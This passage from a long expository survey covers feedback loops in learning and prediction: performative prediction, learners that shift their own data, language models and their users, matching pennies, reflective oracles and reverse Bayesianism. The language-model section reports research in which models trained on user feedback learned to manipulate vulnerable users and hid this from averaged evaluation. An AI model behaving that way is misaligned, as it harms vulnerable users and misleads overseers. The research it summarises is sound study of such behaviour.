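retraining converges to a single stable point from any start. Each round shrinks the distance to that point to at most εβ/γ of what it was. In the festival example with squared error, β and γ are both 2 and ε is the size of the factor, so the condition is that the factor lies between −1 and 1. If the condition fails, retraining may never settle.

In one counterexample, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least ½, and 1 whenever it is lower. Retraining alternates forever between predicting 0 and predicting 1, and no stable model exists. Later work avoids this problem by using mixtures, in which the system chooses at random among several models. In the counterexample, a system that predicts 0.49 half the time and 0.5 the other half gets equal numbers of zeros and ones, and no single prediction would do much better on those data. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative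 Prediction* (2026) shows that any online learning algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than time converges to stability, whatever the distribution map. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) gives a method for finding stable mixtures under convex losses, even if the map has sudden jumps.

The theory still assumes that D itself doesn't change over time, so deploying the same model in two different years must produce the same distribution of data. If the festival's popularity also depended on the weather or on a rival event, the town would be retraining towards a moving point.

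### A stable model that is not the best one

A stable split of patrols can be far from the true split of crime. In the urn model with equal crime rates, any split of patrols produces discoveries in the same proportions, so the discoveries match the predictions and every split is stable, including 90 to 10.

A model may correctly predict the outcomes it helps produce and still not be optimal. In Perdomo and colleagues' example, a model predicts coin tosses. Each coin carries a mark X, which is +1 or −1, and the model gives heads a probability of ½ + θX. The true probability is ½ + μX + εθX, so the prediction itself affects the toss. If μ and ε are both 0.2, the stable value of θ is μ/(1 − ε), or 0.25. For coins marked +1, the model predicts 0.75, and 75 per cent of them land heads. Its average squared error is 0.1875.

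The optimal value is μ/(1 − 2ε), or one third. With this value, the model predicts heads with probability 0.833, but only 76.7 per cent of the coins land heads. Despite this overestimate, its average squared error is lower, at 0.1833. The higher prediction makes heads more likely and the coins therefore easier to predict, which reduces the error by more than the overestimate adds.

When the data depend only weakly on the model, the stable and optimal points lie close together, and Perdomo and colleagues give a bound on the distance. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) concludes that one family of online methods, which keep adjusting their predicted probabilities to match outcomes, naturally leads to stability and not to optimality. This may be preferable, because a system that predicts people could lower its error by making them more predictable, which could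 harm them in a way that making coin flips more predictable would not.

### Learners that gain from changing their data

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied when learning systems change their own inputs to improve their performance. In their example, a news site scores its recommender by how well it predicts clicks. The recommender can improve its score by learning what readers like or by changing the readers. They call the incentive to change readers "hidden" if the learning method would never act on it, however long it trained, and "revealed" if it would.

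They designed two small tests that a learner fails if it acts on the incentive. In one, the learner predicts two random numbers, both with an average of 0, so its best forecast for each is 0. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first will be exactly 0 on the next step. Such a forecast adds at least 0.25 to the current expected squared error and removes all the variance of the first number on the next step.

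In the other, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always earns ½ more than cooperating on the current step, but it lowers the next step's reward by 1. Always defecting therefore earns −½ per step, while always cooperating earns 0. The discount factor is 0, so the agent should ignore the next step's reward and defect.

Ordinary training almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common technique for tuning learning systems. It trains many learners at once, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and slightly changes their settings. With this technique and a large population, learners often failed. An individual learner's training did not reward it for influencing the future, but learners that happened to do so had easier conditions by the time of the comparison,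 so the selection step copied them.

Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from the rewards that follow it, failed even without the selection step. In three of five runs, the agent went on cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. When an agent usually repeats its previous move, most of its rewards come from cooperating twice in a row, which gives a reward of 0, or defecting twice in a row, which gives −½. It can therefore mistake a benefit of its previous move for a benefit of its current one.

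They also simulated a news recommender, assuming that seeing an article raised readers' interest in its topic and that readers who liked what they saw visited more often. Population-based training improved the recommender's accuracy sooner, but readers' interests also changed faster and further, and the mix of readers changed faster. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of reader was left. This extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60 per cent accurate, so testing weaker ones would not have revealed it.

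Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner makes the next step easier, the benefit then goes to the next learner in that copy, not to itself. Swapping reduced failures in both tests to near the normal level, but with 10 learners and a selection step after every move, the agents still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. It did not work well in the news simulation.

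These are toy environments, and the recommender changed its readers under every training method. But the experiments show that the score alone doesn't determine whether a system will exploit its influence. Adding a tuning step to a well-behaved recommender could make it start exploiting its influence, even if the score it is meant to maximise stays the same.

### Language models and their users

Companies now train language models partly on feedback from users, and the models can in turn change those users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models with simulated users whose approval served as the reward. The models reliably learned to manipulate vulnerable users. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and behaved appropriately with everyone else, so an average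 over all users would hardly reveal the problem.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, looked at a loop that needs no manipulation. A model learns its users' opinions and repeats them, the users take the answers as independent confirmation, and the model then learns the strengthened opinions. In their formal version, one model and N − 1 users all try to estimate the same quantity. The model gives each user's opinion a weight λ₁, and each user gives the model's answer a weight λ₂. If

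(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1,

the group almost surely becomes certain of a false value. At or below 1, everyone's estimate converges to the truth. Like the festival's factor, the product measures how much of an opinion comes back after a trip round the loop. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough to pass the threshold.

They also simulated 100 people with a small language model. An adviser, played by the same model, summarised the group's opinions and presented the summary as expertise. On one topic, opinions started in two camps and had almost all converged after 200 rounds. Because the same model played every part, some of this agreement may have come from the model rather than the feedback loop.

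Their most direct evidence comes from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's GPT models. The diversity of concepts in users' messages fell suddenly after OpenAI released new versions and stayed lower, although in some cases it increased over time. The timing fits the hypothesis, but a release can also attract different users or encourage different tasks. Conversation records can't fully separate these causes from a change in what people believe.

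Language models can also create a feedback loop when they train on their own output. *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) studies this loop when users also respond to the quality they get. If a model serves one group badly, that group sends fewer queries, and the next version has less of that group's data to learn from. This resembles the urn model, except that data is missing because users leave rather than because patrols aren't sent.

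Training a model on its own output doesn't always make it worse. *The Anti-Ouroboros Effect* (Adapala, 2025) reports that a small model improved at summarising when a selection step filtered the outputs it was trained on. The paper is a preprint and covers only one model and one task. A selection step can add information the model lacks only if the standards for selection are independent of the model. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) analyses the case where people choose the outputs and the model gradually changes what those people prefer.

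### Finding out whether a prediction changed the outcome

An operator can't recognise these loops from accuracy alone. Suppose a hospital's software warns that a patient is likely to contract HIV, and a doctor prescribes preventive drugs. If the drugs work, the warning will later look like a mistake. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* notes that such software appears to perform worse the more it helps patients. Conversely, *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows in theory that a model can stay accurate after deployment while the decisions based on it harm patients. For instance, if doctors gave less treatment to patients with a poor prognosis, more of them would die, and the prognosis would look correct.

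The direct way to find out, which *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) proposes, is to give randomly chosen groups different predictions and test whether their outcomes differ. In the hospital, this could mean withholding the software's output for some patients, which becomes hard to justify once doctors rely on it. Gower-Winter and Krempl also found that under some conditions too few interventions are available to detect an effect. If a prediction raises the rate of some outcome from 10 to 12 per cent, a standard test needs about 3,800 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A hospital with 500 suitable patients a year would have to run the experiment for about 15 years, and D would have to stay the same throughout.

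## Two learners playing matching pennies

An opponent in a game often gains by proving a prediction wrong, unlike people who read a forecast of festival attendance, who may change their plans but gain nothing if the forecast fails. Matching pennies is one of the simplest such games. Two players choose heads or tails at the same time. If the coins match, one player, the matcher, wins a penny from the other, the mismatcher. If they differ, the mismatcher wins the penny.

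Suppose the mismatcher plays heads with probability q. The matcher's expected payoff is then 2q − 1 for heads and 1 − 2q for tails, which are equal only if q is ½. For any other q, the matcher should always choose the likelier side. But then the mismatcher should always choose the opposite side, which gives the matcher a reason to switch. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In matching pennies, the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to choose heads with probability ½.

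### The other player as part of the environment

The matcher's environment includes the mismatcher's policy, because that policy helps to decide what the matcher observes and earns. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, define each agent's "subjective environment" by combining the rules of the game with the policies of all the other agents and averaging over whatever the agent doesn't see. Take two players who both observe the state s. The agent picks action a, and the other player picks b with probability π(b | s). The agent then faces

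p₁(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π(b | s)·p(s′ | s, a, b)

r₁(s, a) = Σ_b π(b | s)·r(s, a, b)

The functions p and r on the right are the fixed rules of the game. The agent experiences the laws p₁ and r₁, which can change whenever π does. If the mismatcher's probability of heads falls from 0.7 to 0.3, the matcher's expected payoff for heads falls from 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4 to 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. If the state records the last pair of coins, the transition probabilities change too. After the matcher plays heads, the probability that the next state is "two heads" falls from 0.7 to 0.3.

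Khetarpal and colleagues suggest that most of the non-stationarity in human life arises this way, because huge numbers of other agents change their behaviour for reasons we may not know. One can describe the opponent's policy as a missing variable, like the market on the delivery robot's bridge. Unlike the market, though, an opponent who learns reacts to the agent's own moves.

### Two learners that count

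In fictitious play, a simple learning method from game theory, a player counts how often its opponent has played each side, takes those shares as the probabilities for the next round and picks the best reply. Suppose both players learn this way, each starting with half a head already counted to prevent ties.

| Rounds | Matcher plays | Mismatcher plays | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heads | Tails | Mismatcher |
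| 2–3 | Tails | Tails | Matcher |
| 4–6 | Tails | Heads | Mismatcher |
| 7–10 | Heads | Heads | Matcher |
| 11–15 | Heads | Tails | Mismatcher |
| 16–21 | Tails | Tails | Matcher |

After round 1, the matcher's count is one tail to half a head, so it switches to tails and starts winning. The mismatcher's count still has more heads than tails, so it keeps playing tails until the end of round 3, when the matcher's tails outnumber its heads. The mismatcher then switches to heads, and the matcher loses three rounds before it switches too. Each winning streak is one round longer than the last because the loser has a larger imbalance in its count to reverse before it switches.

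After 10,000 rounds, a streak lasts about 140 rounds, and both learners' forecasts stay within one percentage point of 50 per cent. Neither player ever randomises, but each forecasts about a 50 per cent chance of heads when its opponent is certain to play one particular side. Foster and Young (2001) use fictitious play to make this distinction in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*. In games like matching pennies, the average behaviour approaches the equilibrium, so an outside observer sees a regular pattern, but the players don't necessarily learn to predict each other.

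### The grain of truth

Each counting learner assumed its opponent was a coin with a fixed bias. It gave no weight to the possibility that its opponent was another counting learner, which was the case. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that Bayesian players can do much better if their hypothesis classes are wide enough.

In their setting, the players repeat the same game forever, see all of each other's moves and know their own payoffs. Each begins with a prior belief about the strategies the others might follow over the whole repeated game, updates it by Bayes' rule and maximises expected discounted payoff. The prior contains a "grain of truth" if it gives positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others really follow. In that case, with probability 1, the players learn to predict one another. Their play also comes close to that of an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which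 nobody could gain more than a small amount ε by switching strategy.

A tiny grain is enough because, if the true strategy has prior weight w, the player's belief gives any sequence of moves at least w times the probability that the true strategy gives it. Suppose the opponent follows a deterministic rule and w is one in a million. The player's belief must then give the opponent's actual sequence of moves a probability of at least one in a million. Each time the player gives the actual next move a probability of only ½, the probability of the whole sequence is halved. This can happen at most 19 times, since a twentieth halving would take it below one in a million.

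The condition does hold in some small cases. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Leike and colleagues describe a class of strategies for the repeated game in which a player cooperates until some chosen round, or until the opponent defects, and defects from then on. Whatever probabilities a player gives to these strategies, the best reply is also in the class. Two such players either cooperate forever or end up defecting forever.

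Adding tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, may mean that the class no longer contains the best reply. Leike and colleagues call this typical, because a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the environments it considers. When two such agents play each other, each is part of the other's environment, and they cannot both be the more powerful one.

### Why the condition is hard to meet

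Foster and Young illustrate the difficulty with two Bayesian players who each assume the other is flipping a coin with some fixed but unknown bias. In their version of matching pennies, the payoffs are slightly irregular, so a player's updated belief almost never makes heads and tails exactly equal in value. Each player therefore chooses one side with certainty in each round, but the choice changes between rounds. No coin with a fixed bias behaves like that, so each player's true strategy lies outside the other's hypothesis class.

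Widening the classes to include players who believe in fixed coins only moves the problem. The best reply to such a player is a strategy that outguesses it, which the wider class may not include. John Nachbar turned this difficulty into a general theorem in 1997. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, restate it for games like matching pennies as a conflict between four properties, which no class of strategies can have together:

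- Learnability: each player learns to predict the other's moves.
- Caution and symmetry: simple modifications of a strategy, such as swapping heads and tails, give another strategy in the class.
- Purity: for every strategy that randomises, the class contains a deterministic one that only makes moves to which the first gives more than some minimum probability.
- Consistency: each player always has a nearly best reply in the class.

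Matching pennies shows where the conflict comes from. Swapping heads and tails in any deterministic strategy for the matcher gives the mismatcher a strategy that wins every round against it. A matcher that learned to predict this mismatcher would start to win, so it could not still be following the original strategy, which always loses.

Foster and Young's own result doesn't restrict the players' beliefs or learning rules. In their version of the game, the players compete for prizes instead of pennies. If both show heads, for example, B buys A an ice cream, and if both show tails, B buys A a milkshake. Each player knows how much they like each prize but not how much the other player likes it. Suppose first that both care only about the current round, and that B has alternated between tails and heads for ten rounds, ending with heads.

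A, the matcher, sees the pattern, expects tails and decides to play tails. If B predicts well, she expects this and plays heads, which makes A's forecast wrong. The same thing happens with any other pair of definite plans, because one player would lose and would have chosen differently with a correct forecast. So both players can predict well only if at least one of them intends to randomise.

A rational player randomises only when both actions have exactly the same expected value. Say the history leads B to expect heads from A with probability 0.127. For B to toss a coin, her tastes would have to satisfy

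0.127·u(buying an ice cream) + 0.873·u(winning crisps) = 0.127·u(winning a cola) + 0.873·u(buying a milkshake)

where u is the value she puts on each outcome. There are only finitely many possible histories of ten rounds, so B can hold only finitely many forecasts at this point, and each gives one such equation. If her tastes are the result of a random draw from a continuous range, the probability that they satisfy any of these equations is zero. The same is true in every later round. In each round, therefore, at least one player is making a bad forecast.

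James Jordan had used this kind of argument for short-sighted players in 1993. Foster and Young extended it to players who care about the future, which is harder because patient players might settle into conditional strategies that are predictable without randomising. Their proof uses the fact that matching pennies is almost zero-sum. If both players forecast well, neither can expect to gain much, since the other can always limit its losses by tossing a fair coin. A player who strongly favoured heads or tails would let the other gain more than that, so both must randomise for many rounds in a row. This again requires an exact coincidence in the payoffs. For almost all payoffs, with probability 1, at least one player never learns to predict and play doesn't come close to equilibrium.

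The word "exactly" is important here because a player willing to toss a coin whenever two actions differed by a hundredth of a penny would not need the coincidence. The theorem therefore applies to perfectly rational players, but not necessarily to slightly careless ones.

### Oracles that can answer questions about themselves

A program could try to predict its opponent by running the opponent's code. But if the opponent does the same, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither finishes. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) introduced an imaginary device, called an oracle, that avoids this problem. A program can ask the oracle whether a given program, on a given input, outputs 1 with a probability greater than p. The program being asked about may also consult the oracle. The oracle must answer "yes" if the probability is greater than p and "no" if it is less. If the probability is exactly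 p, the oracle may answer at random, and it also has some freedom in its answer when a program might run forever.

This freedom resolves the liar paradox. Consider a program that queries the oracle about whether it will output 1 with probability greater than ½, then does the opposite of what the answer implies. If the oracle always answers "yes", the program outputs 0, and if it always answers "no", the program outputs 1, so both answers are wrong. As in matching pennies, the only consistent solution is to randomize evenly. If the oracle answers "yes" half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly ½, and at that value any answer is allowed.

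Leike and colleagues take as their hypothesis class all the environments that a program with access to one such oracle can produce. A Bayesian mixture of these environments is itself in the class. An optimal policy for any of them is also computable with the oracle. To choose between actions α and β, whose values V lie between 0 and 1, the agent asks about a program that outputs 1 with probability

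(V(α) − V(β) + 1)/2

and sets p to ½. If α is worth more, the probability is above ½, the answer is "yes" and the agent takes α. If β is worth more, the agent takes β. If the two are equal, the answer may be random, but either action is optimal. An environment that contains another Bayesian agent of the same kind is therefore still in the class, and each agent's prior has its grain of truth.

The class avoids Nachbar's conflict because it does not satisfy purity. One of its randomising strategies plays, in round t, the opposite of what the t-th program on a list would play, so no deterministic strategy in the class can match it in every round.

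Wyeth and colleagues reply to Foster and Young that their own class is countable, so it doesn't allow arbitrary real-valued disturbances of the payoffs. The oracle's freedom in handling programs that never finish also affects the players' beliefs, and can make heads and tails exactly equal in value. The two theorems are compatible because Foster and Young's covers almost all payoffs in a continuous range, and the payoffs that a program can compute form a countable set, which has probability zero in that range.

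### What the oracle buys and what it costs

In a known game that the players repeat forever, Bayesian players with such beliefs come close to an ε-Nash equilibrium. This claim appeared in the 2016 paper, but Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote that paper, say the result wasn't fully formulated or proved there. They supply a proof. In matching pennies, players who discount the future steeply end up playing close to equilibrium, choosing each side about half the time.

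A grain of truth is not enough when the players don't know which game they are in. Leike and colleagues construct a case in which the matcher repeatedly plays heads, heads, tails, while the mismatcher always plays heads and loses two rounds in three. The mismatcher would win two rounds in three if it always played tails. But each player starts out almost certain that any change to its routine would make it lose forever, so neither tries one. Both correctly predict what will happen if they carry on, but the mismatcher, like the delivery robot that stopped trying the bridge, never collects the evidence that would correct its belief about switching.

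Thompson sampling fixes this by making the agent explore. The agent draws a whole environment, rather than a guess about each option, and acts optimally for that environment for long enough before drawing again. If every player does this, the probability that a given player is within ε of its best reply tends to 1 in any computable game. The players don't need to know at first that other players exist.

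However, no program can compute a reflective oracle. Leike and colleagues prove that some reflective oracles are "limit computable", meaning a program can produce a series of answers that converge on the right one. Their program builds a table of answers to the first k questions and checks it for contradictions by running each program the questions are about for k steps. It then extends the table, backtracking when it gets stuck. The early entries eventually settle, but nobody can tell when they have. The theorems also don't establish how many rounds the players need.

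All the players must also share the same oracle, which in effect gives them some of the coordination they were supposed to achieve by learning. Reflective oracles can differ in how they settle the undetermined cases, so players with different ones might not make consistent predictions. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify for humans, though they speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind.

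Later work has applied the same idea to agents that predict themselves. Wyeth and colleagues consider an agent that forecasts its own future actions instead of planning them, and use reflective oracles to construct a class of policies that includes this agent. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also treats the agent as part of the universe it predicts. Its agents use a mixture over whole universes, some of which contain agents that use the same mixture. The oracle answers questions about that mixture, and the paper shows that such an oracle exists for a prior that favours universes with short programs. These results concern idealised agents and do not cover the limits of an agent much smaller than its world.

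### Treating change as a player

In *Environment Shift Games*, Mey and Oliehoek (2021) propose treating any changing environment as a game with another agent in it, rather than asking how to cope with the non-stationarity that other agents cause. They want to improve on methods that respond only after a change, either by detecting it and then adapting or by gradually forgetting old data.

In their main example, a fashion company predicts that customers will like a certain item and floods the market with it, after which demand wears off. They give demand its own "shift variable", work out its causes and effects, and use both in planning. In the hidden-mode model of the lift, the modes were treated as independent of the agent's actions, but a shift variable can depend on those actions. The company can therefore foresee the effect of flooding the market and steer demand by offering less.

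Mey and Oliehoek represent the part of the change that the company can't model as an adversary who gains whatever the company loses. The designers limit the adversary's powers according to what they know. For instance, it might be able to reduce demand for some products but not all. The company then chooses the policy with the best guaranteed result.

Matching pennies is a hard test for this proposal. If the opponent can choose any probability of heads, the best average payoff the matcher can guarantee is 0, which it gets by tossing a fair coin. If the matcher knows that the opponent's probability of heads will stay between 0.6 and 0.8, playing heads guarantees an average of at least +0.2 a round. But if those limits are wrong and the probability falls to 0.3, the matcher loses an average of 0.4 a round for as long as it keeps playing heads.

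The matcher can both predict and steer a mismatcher that learns by counting. By keeping the same count, the matcher knows every move in advance. With the same starting count as before, it alternates between tails and heads, starting with tails. Each of its moves tips the count, which makes the mismatcher switch sides, and the matcher switches with it. The matcher wins all of the first 21 rounds, compared with 12 when both players were counting. Once the count is included as an extra variable, what had seemed to be a changing environment follows a fixed rule.

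This works because the mismatcher doesn't model the matcher in return. If it did, the two would be back in Foster and Young's situation, and no choice of shift variable would guarantee good forecasts for both. The proposal is therefore strongest where the other agents are simpler than the agent modeling them, or where the change follows its own pattern, such as rush hour or sensor wear. Mey and Oliehoek say that their games "sometimes" solve non-stationarity, and that nothing can anticipate change that has no regularity. They offer no experiments, and such games are generally hard to solve even when the right model is known.

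The impossibility results do not rule out the worst-case half of the proposal, because a player who tosses a fair coin every round needs no forecast. Foster and Young rely on this in their proof. If the disturbances change each payoff by at most a hundredth of a penny, the coin-tosser loses at most a hundredth of a penny a round on average, whatever the opponent does.

That guarantee is less useful when the players' interests overlap. Two people who meet in a narrow corridor want to step to different sides. Someone preparing for an adversary would toss a coin to choose a side and bump into the other person half the time, although both would be better off with a fixed habit. Mey and Oliehoek allow designers to drop the assumption of strict rivalry in such cases, but the agent then needs a realistic model of what the other person will do, and that person may be modelling the agent too.

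## Beliefs and goals when new kinds of things appear

In matching pennies, both players know from the start that a coin can only show heads or tails, but they may not have the right hypothesis about each other's strategy. An agent can also encounter an outcome that its model cannot represent, such as a new kind of weather or object. The agent then has to decide how strongly to believe in that outcome. If the designers wrote the agent's goal in the terms of the old model, someone also has to work out what the goal now means.

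### Small worlds

Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, starts from a list of states. In *Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954), Savage gives the example of a cook making an omelette. Five good eggs are in a bowl, and the cook has to decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. A state settles whatever is uncertain, in this case whether the egg is good, and an act assigns a consequence to each state. The cook gives each state a probability and each consequence a utility, then picks the act with the highest average utility. The acts and consequences below are Savage's, but the utilities in brackets and the 10 per cent chance that the egg is rotten are made up.

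| Act | Egg good | Egg rotten | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | Six-egg omelette (6) | No omelette (0) | 5.4 |
| Break into saucer | Six-egg omelette, saucer to wash (5.7) | Five-egg omelette, saucer to wash (4.7) | 5.6 |
| Throw away | Five-egg omelette (5) | Five-egg omelette (5) | 5.0 |

The saucer is the best choice here, though the bowl would be better if the chance of a rotten egg were below 6 per cent.

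The cook may also wonder whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelette. Savage handles this by listing four states instead of two, one for each combination of answers to the two questions. This works for any question the cook can think of, but it doesn't help a cook who has never heard of salmonella, which can make a family ill even if the egg smells fresh.

Savage knew that nobody could list every possible state of the world. Taken to its extreme, his theory would require a person to choose one detailed plan for the rest of their life, taking all those states into account. He called this "utterly ridiculous" and said people couldn't even plan a picnic or play a game of chess that way. Instead, they isolate a problem small enough to think through, which he called a small world. He couldn't give general criteria for choosing one and suspected that it was a matter of judgement and experience.

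A result that looks definite in a small world is usually a gamble in the larger one. In another of Savage's examples, Jones is choosing between a sedan and a convertible. He may treat owning the convertible as a definite result, but its value depends on whether he gets his holiday in the sun and whether illness in the family leaves him short of money.

According to Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, modern Bayesians proceed as if Bayesian decision theory were always the rational way to choose, although its inventor, Savage, restricted it to small worlds. *Making decisions in large worlds* uses two proverbs from Savage to distinguish small worlds from large ones. In a small world you can always look before you leap, while a large world has some bridges that you can't cross until you come to them.

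Savage said he made the restriction because the task would otherwise be too large, which is a different problem from not knowing what to list. He defined a smaller world as one that merges states of the larger world without leaving any out, although he allowed that people may sometimes ignore states they regard as virtually impossible. The infected egg is therefore already in the cook's small world, merged with the good eggs, and the utility of "six-egg omelette" should be an average that includes food poisoning. A cook who has never heard of salmonella can't calculate that average, however long they think.

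Boult and colleagues point out that if designers generate surprises during training to prepare an agent for unlisted events, the generator itself defines a closed world. A generator that alters the gravity, wind and pole length in CartPole will never add a second pole, and extending it to add poles still wouldn't let it drop a cat on the cart. The argument is sound, but a closed world can be any size, and training in a large one may still prepare an agent for things outside it.

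Boult and colleagues therefore define novelty by a test for recognizing it instead of a procedure for generating it. But the test has to compare states in some format. Their framework represents each world state as a fixed-length list of real numbers, so the test also relies on the assumption that world states fit this format.

### Why conditioning leaves zero at zero

A Bayesian agent learns by conditioning. When it learns A, its new probability for B becomes

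P_A(B) = P(A and B) / P(A), provided that P(A) > 0.

Suppose a person knows of only two kinds of weather and gives rain a probability of 0.6 and sun 0.4. Hail could be added to the list with probability 0, but then P(A and hail) is 0 for every A, so no evidence can raise the probability of hail. If somebody reports that it is hailing, the formula for conditional probability divides zero by zero. If hail isn't on the list, it has no probability at all, and "rain or sun" stays at probability 1 whatever else the person learns.

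The economists Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed a rule for updating beliefs when a person's universe expands. According to Karni and Vierø, the universe can only shrink in ordinary Bayesian learning, because evidence rules out states but never adds any.

The hail problem has two versions. In the first, a person can conceive of a state but believes it to be impossible. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and mosquitoes that carried yellow fever bred in the bowls. The doctors knew about the bowls and the fever, but it didn't occur to them that the bowls could contribute to the fever. In the second version, a new consequence or a new act appears. Columbus could consider that he might reach India, turn back or sink, but he couldn't have considered that he might discover a new continent.

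Karni and Vierø model a growing universe by building its states from the acts and consequences that a person knows of. Each state assigns one consequence to every act, so two acts and two consequences give 2² = 4 conceivable states. A third consequence adds five states to these four, making 3² = 9. Adding a third act instead splits each of the original four states in two, according to the new act's consequence, making 2³ = 8. The discovery about yellow fever adds no conceivable states but gives some existing ones a positive probability for the first time.

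### Keeping the old ratios

Under Karni and Vierø's rule, discovering a new possibility reduces the probabilities of the old ones by the same factor. If the person discovers hail and gives it a probability of 0.2, the person multiplies the old probabilities by 0.8. Rain goes from 0.6 to 0.48 and sun from 0.4 to 0.32, so rain is still one and a half times as likely as sun. The name "reverse Bayesianism" fits because conditioning undoes this step. If the person then learned that hail was impossible, conditioning would divide both numbers by 0.8, restoring 0.6 and 0.4.

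Karni and Vierø derive the rule from conditions on how a person chooses. Besides the usual axioms of expected utility, they require that a discovery doesn't change how the person ranks lotteries over familiar prizes. They also require that a discovery doesn't change which of two acts the person prefers if both acts have the same consequence in every new state.

For example, one ticket pays £10 if it rains, another pays £14 if it is sunny, and neither pays anything if it hails. Someone who goes by average winnings values the rain ticket at £6.00 and the sun ticket at £5.60 before the discovery. Under the proportional rule, the values fall to £4.80 and £4.48, so the rain ticket is still better. If the 0.2 probability of hail had come from rain alone, the values would be £4.00 and £5.60, and the person would switch to the sun ticket even though both tickets pay nothing in hail.

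The rule doesn't determine how probable hail should be. It also fixes the utilities of the old consequences but not the utility of the new one. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't explain where an agent's initial probabilities come from either. That seems fair, but a reverse Bayesian has to make such a choice after every discovery, not just once.

In a later version of the theory (Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø, 2020, *Reverse Bayesianism*), a discovery can also rule out states that the person had thought possible.

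### When the discovery changes the ratio

Philosophers have applied the rule more widely, and the objections are mainly to these wider versions. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, distinguish expansion, which adds a possibility beside the old ones, from refinement, which splits old possibilities into finer ones. Adding hail is an expansion. Realising that rain can be warm or cold is a refinement, and the rule then keeps the probability of rain at 0.6 and divides it between the two kinds.

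In their counterexamples, the discovery is itself relevant to the old question. A man sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. He becomes convinced that the two are having an affair rather than just being warm friends. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for his birthday, a possibility he had never considered. An affair now seems less likely to him, relative to warm friendship, than it did before, and this change is not irrational.

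The same can happen with a refinement. A woman is wondering whether her local cinema is showing a thriller or a comedy, in French or German. Then it occurs to her that the film's language could be easy or difficult. She thinks the owner is simple-minded and so expects easy language, which she associates with thrillers. To use made-up numbers, suppose she first gave a thriller and a comedy a probability of 0.5 each. If she now gives easy language a probability of 0.8, and a thriller a probability of 0.7 if the language is easy and 0.4 if it is difficult, her overall probability of a thriller rises to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.64.

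Steele and Stefánsson consider several defenses of the rule. One is that "they are having an affair" is a different proposition once a surprise party is possible, so the old ratio hasn't changed but no longer applies. They find this ad hoc, and it would make the rule much less interesting. Another is that the woman should have expected an easy film all along and has only corrected sloppy reasoning. But she hadn't considered that a film's language could be hard or easy, and without that link she couldn't draw the inference.

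A third reply is that awareness first grows without changing the ratios, and a separate act of learning then changes them. Steele and Stefánsson object that this second step would be odd and spontaneous, with nothing to justify it. Their objection is convincing in the cinema example, where the woman receives no new information, but less so in the party example, because a friend's suggestion is also testimony that the friend finds a party plausible.

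A narrower proposal is that the ratio between the probabilities of two old propositions should stay fixed if the new possibilities exclude both or favour neither. Hail passes this test because it excludes both rain and sun. But the test uses the probabilities a person holds after the discovery, so it is better for checking a finished set of beliefs than for forming one.

### Another tenant and another tails

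The narrower rule also has problems with cases that combine expansion with refinement, which Steele and Stefánsson did not design it for. Mahtani (2020) gives two such cases in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*.

In the first, a guest hears singing from the shower in a flat that Bob shares with his landlord. As far as the guest knows, nobody else lives there, so the guest gives "the landlord" and "Bob" a probability of 0.5 each. "A tenant is singing" also gets 0.5, because Bob is the only tenant the guest has thought of. The guest then realizes there may be another tenant. If every old ratio has to stay the same, "Bob" and "a tenant" must remain equally probable, so the guest has to give the other tenant a probability of 0 despite having thought of them.

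In the second case, someone is about to see a fair coin tossed and believes that coins of this kind always have a lion on the tails side. They assign a probability of 0.5 each to heads, tails and "lion". They then become aware that some of these coins have Stonehenge on the tails side.

If the new possibility gets 0.2 in each case, there are two natural ways to make room for it:

| Case | Shrink both old outcomes equally | Take all the room from one |
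|---|---|---|
| Singer | Landlord 0.4, Bob 0.4, other tenant 0.2 | Landlord 0.5, Bob 0.3, other tenant 0.2 |
| Coin | Heads 0.4, lion 0.4, Stonehenge 0.2 | Heads 0.5, lion 0.3, Stonehenge 0.2 |

The first way is sensible for the singer, since a second tenant makes it more likely that a tenant is singing, but it is absurd for the coin, where it would raise the probability of tails to 0.6 just because somebody had thought about the coin's design. The narrower rule gives the first answer in both cases. Mahtani concludes that no formal restriction on the rule will produce the right answer in both, because the old probabilities are the same in each.

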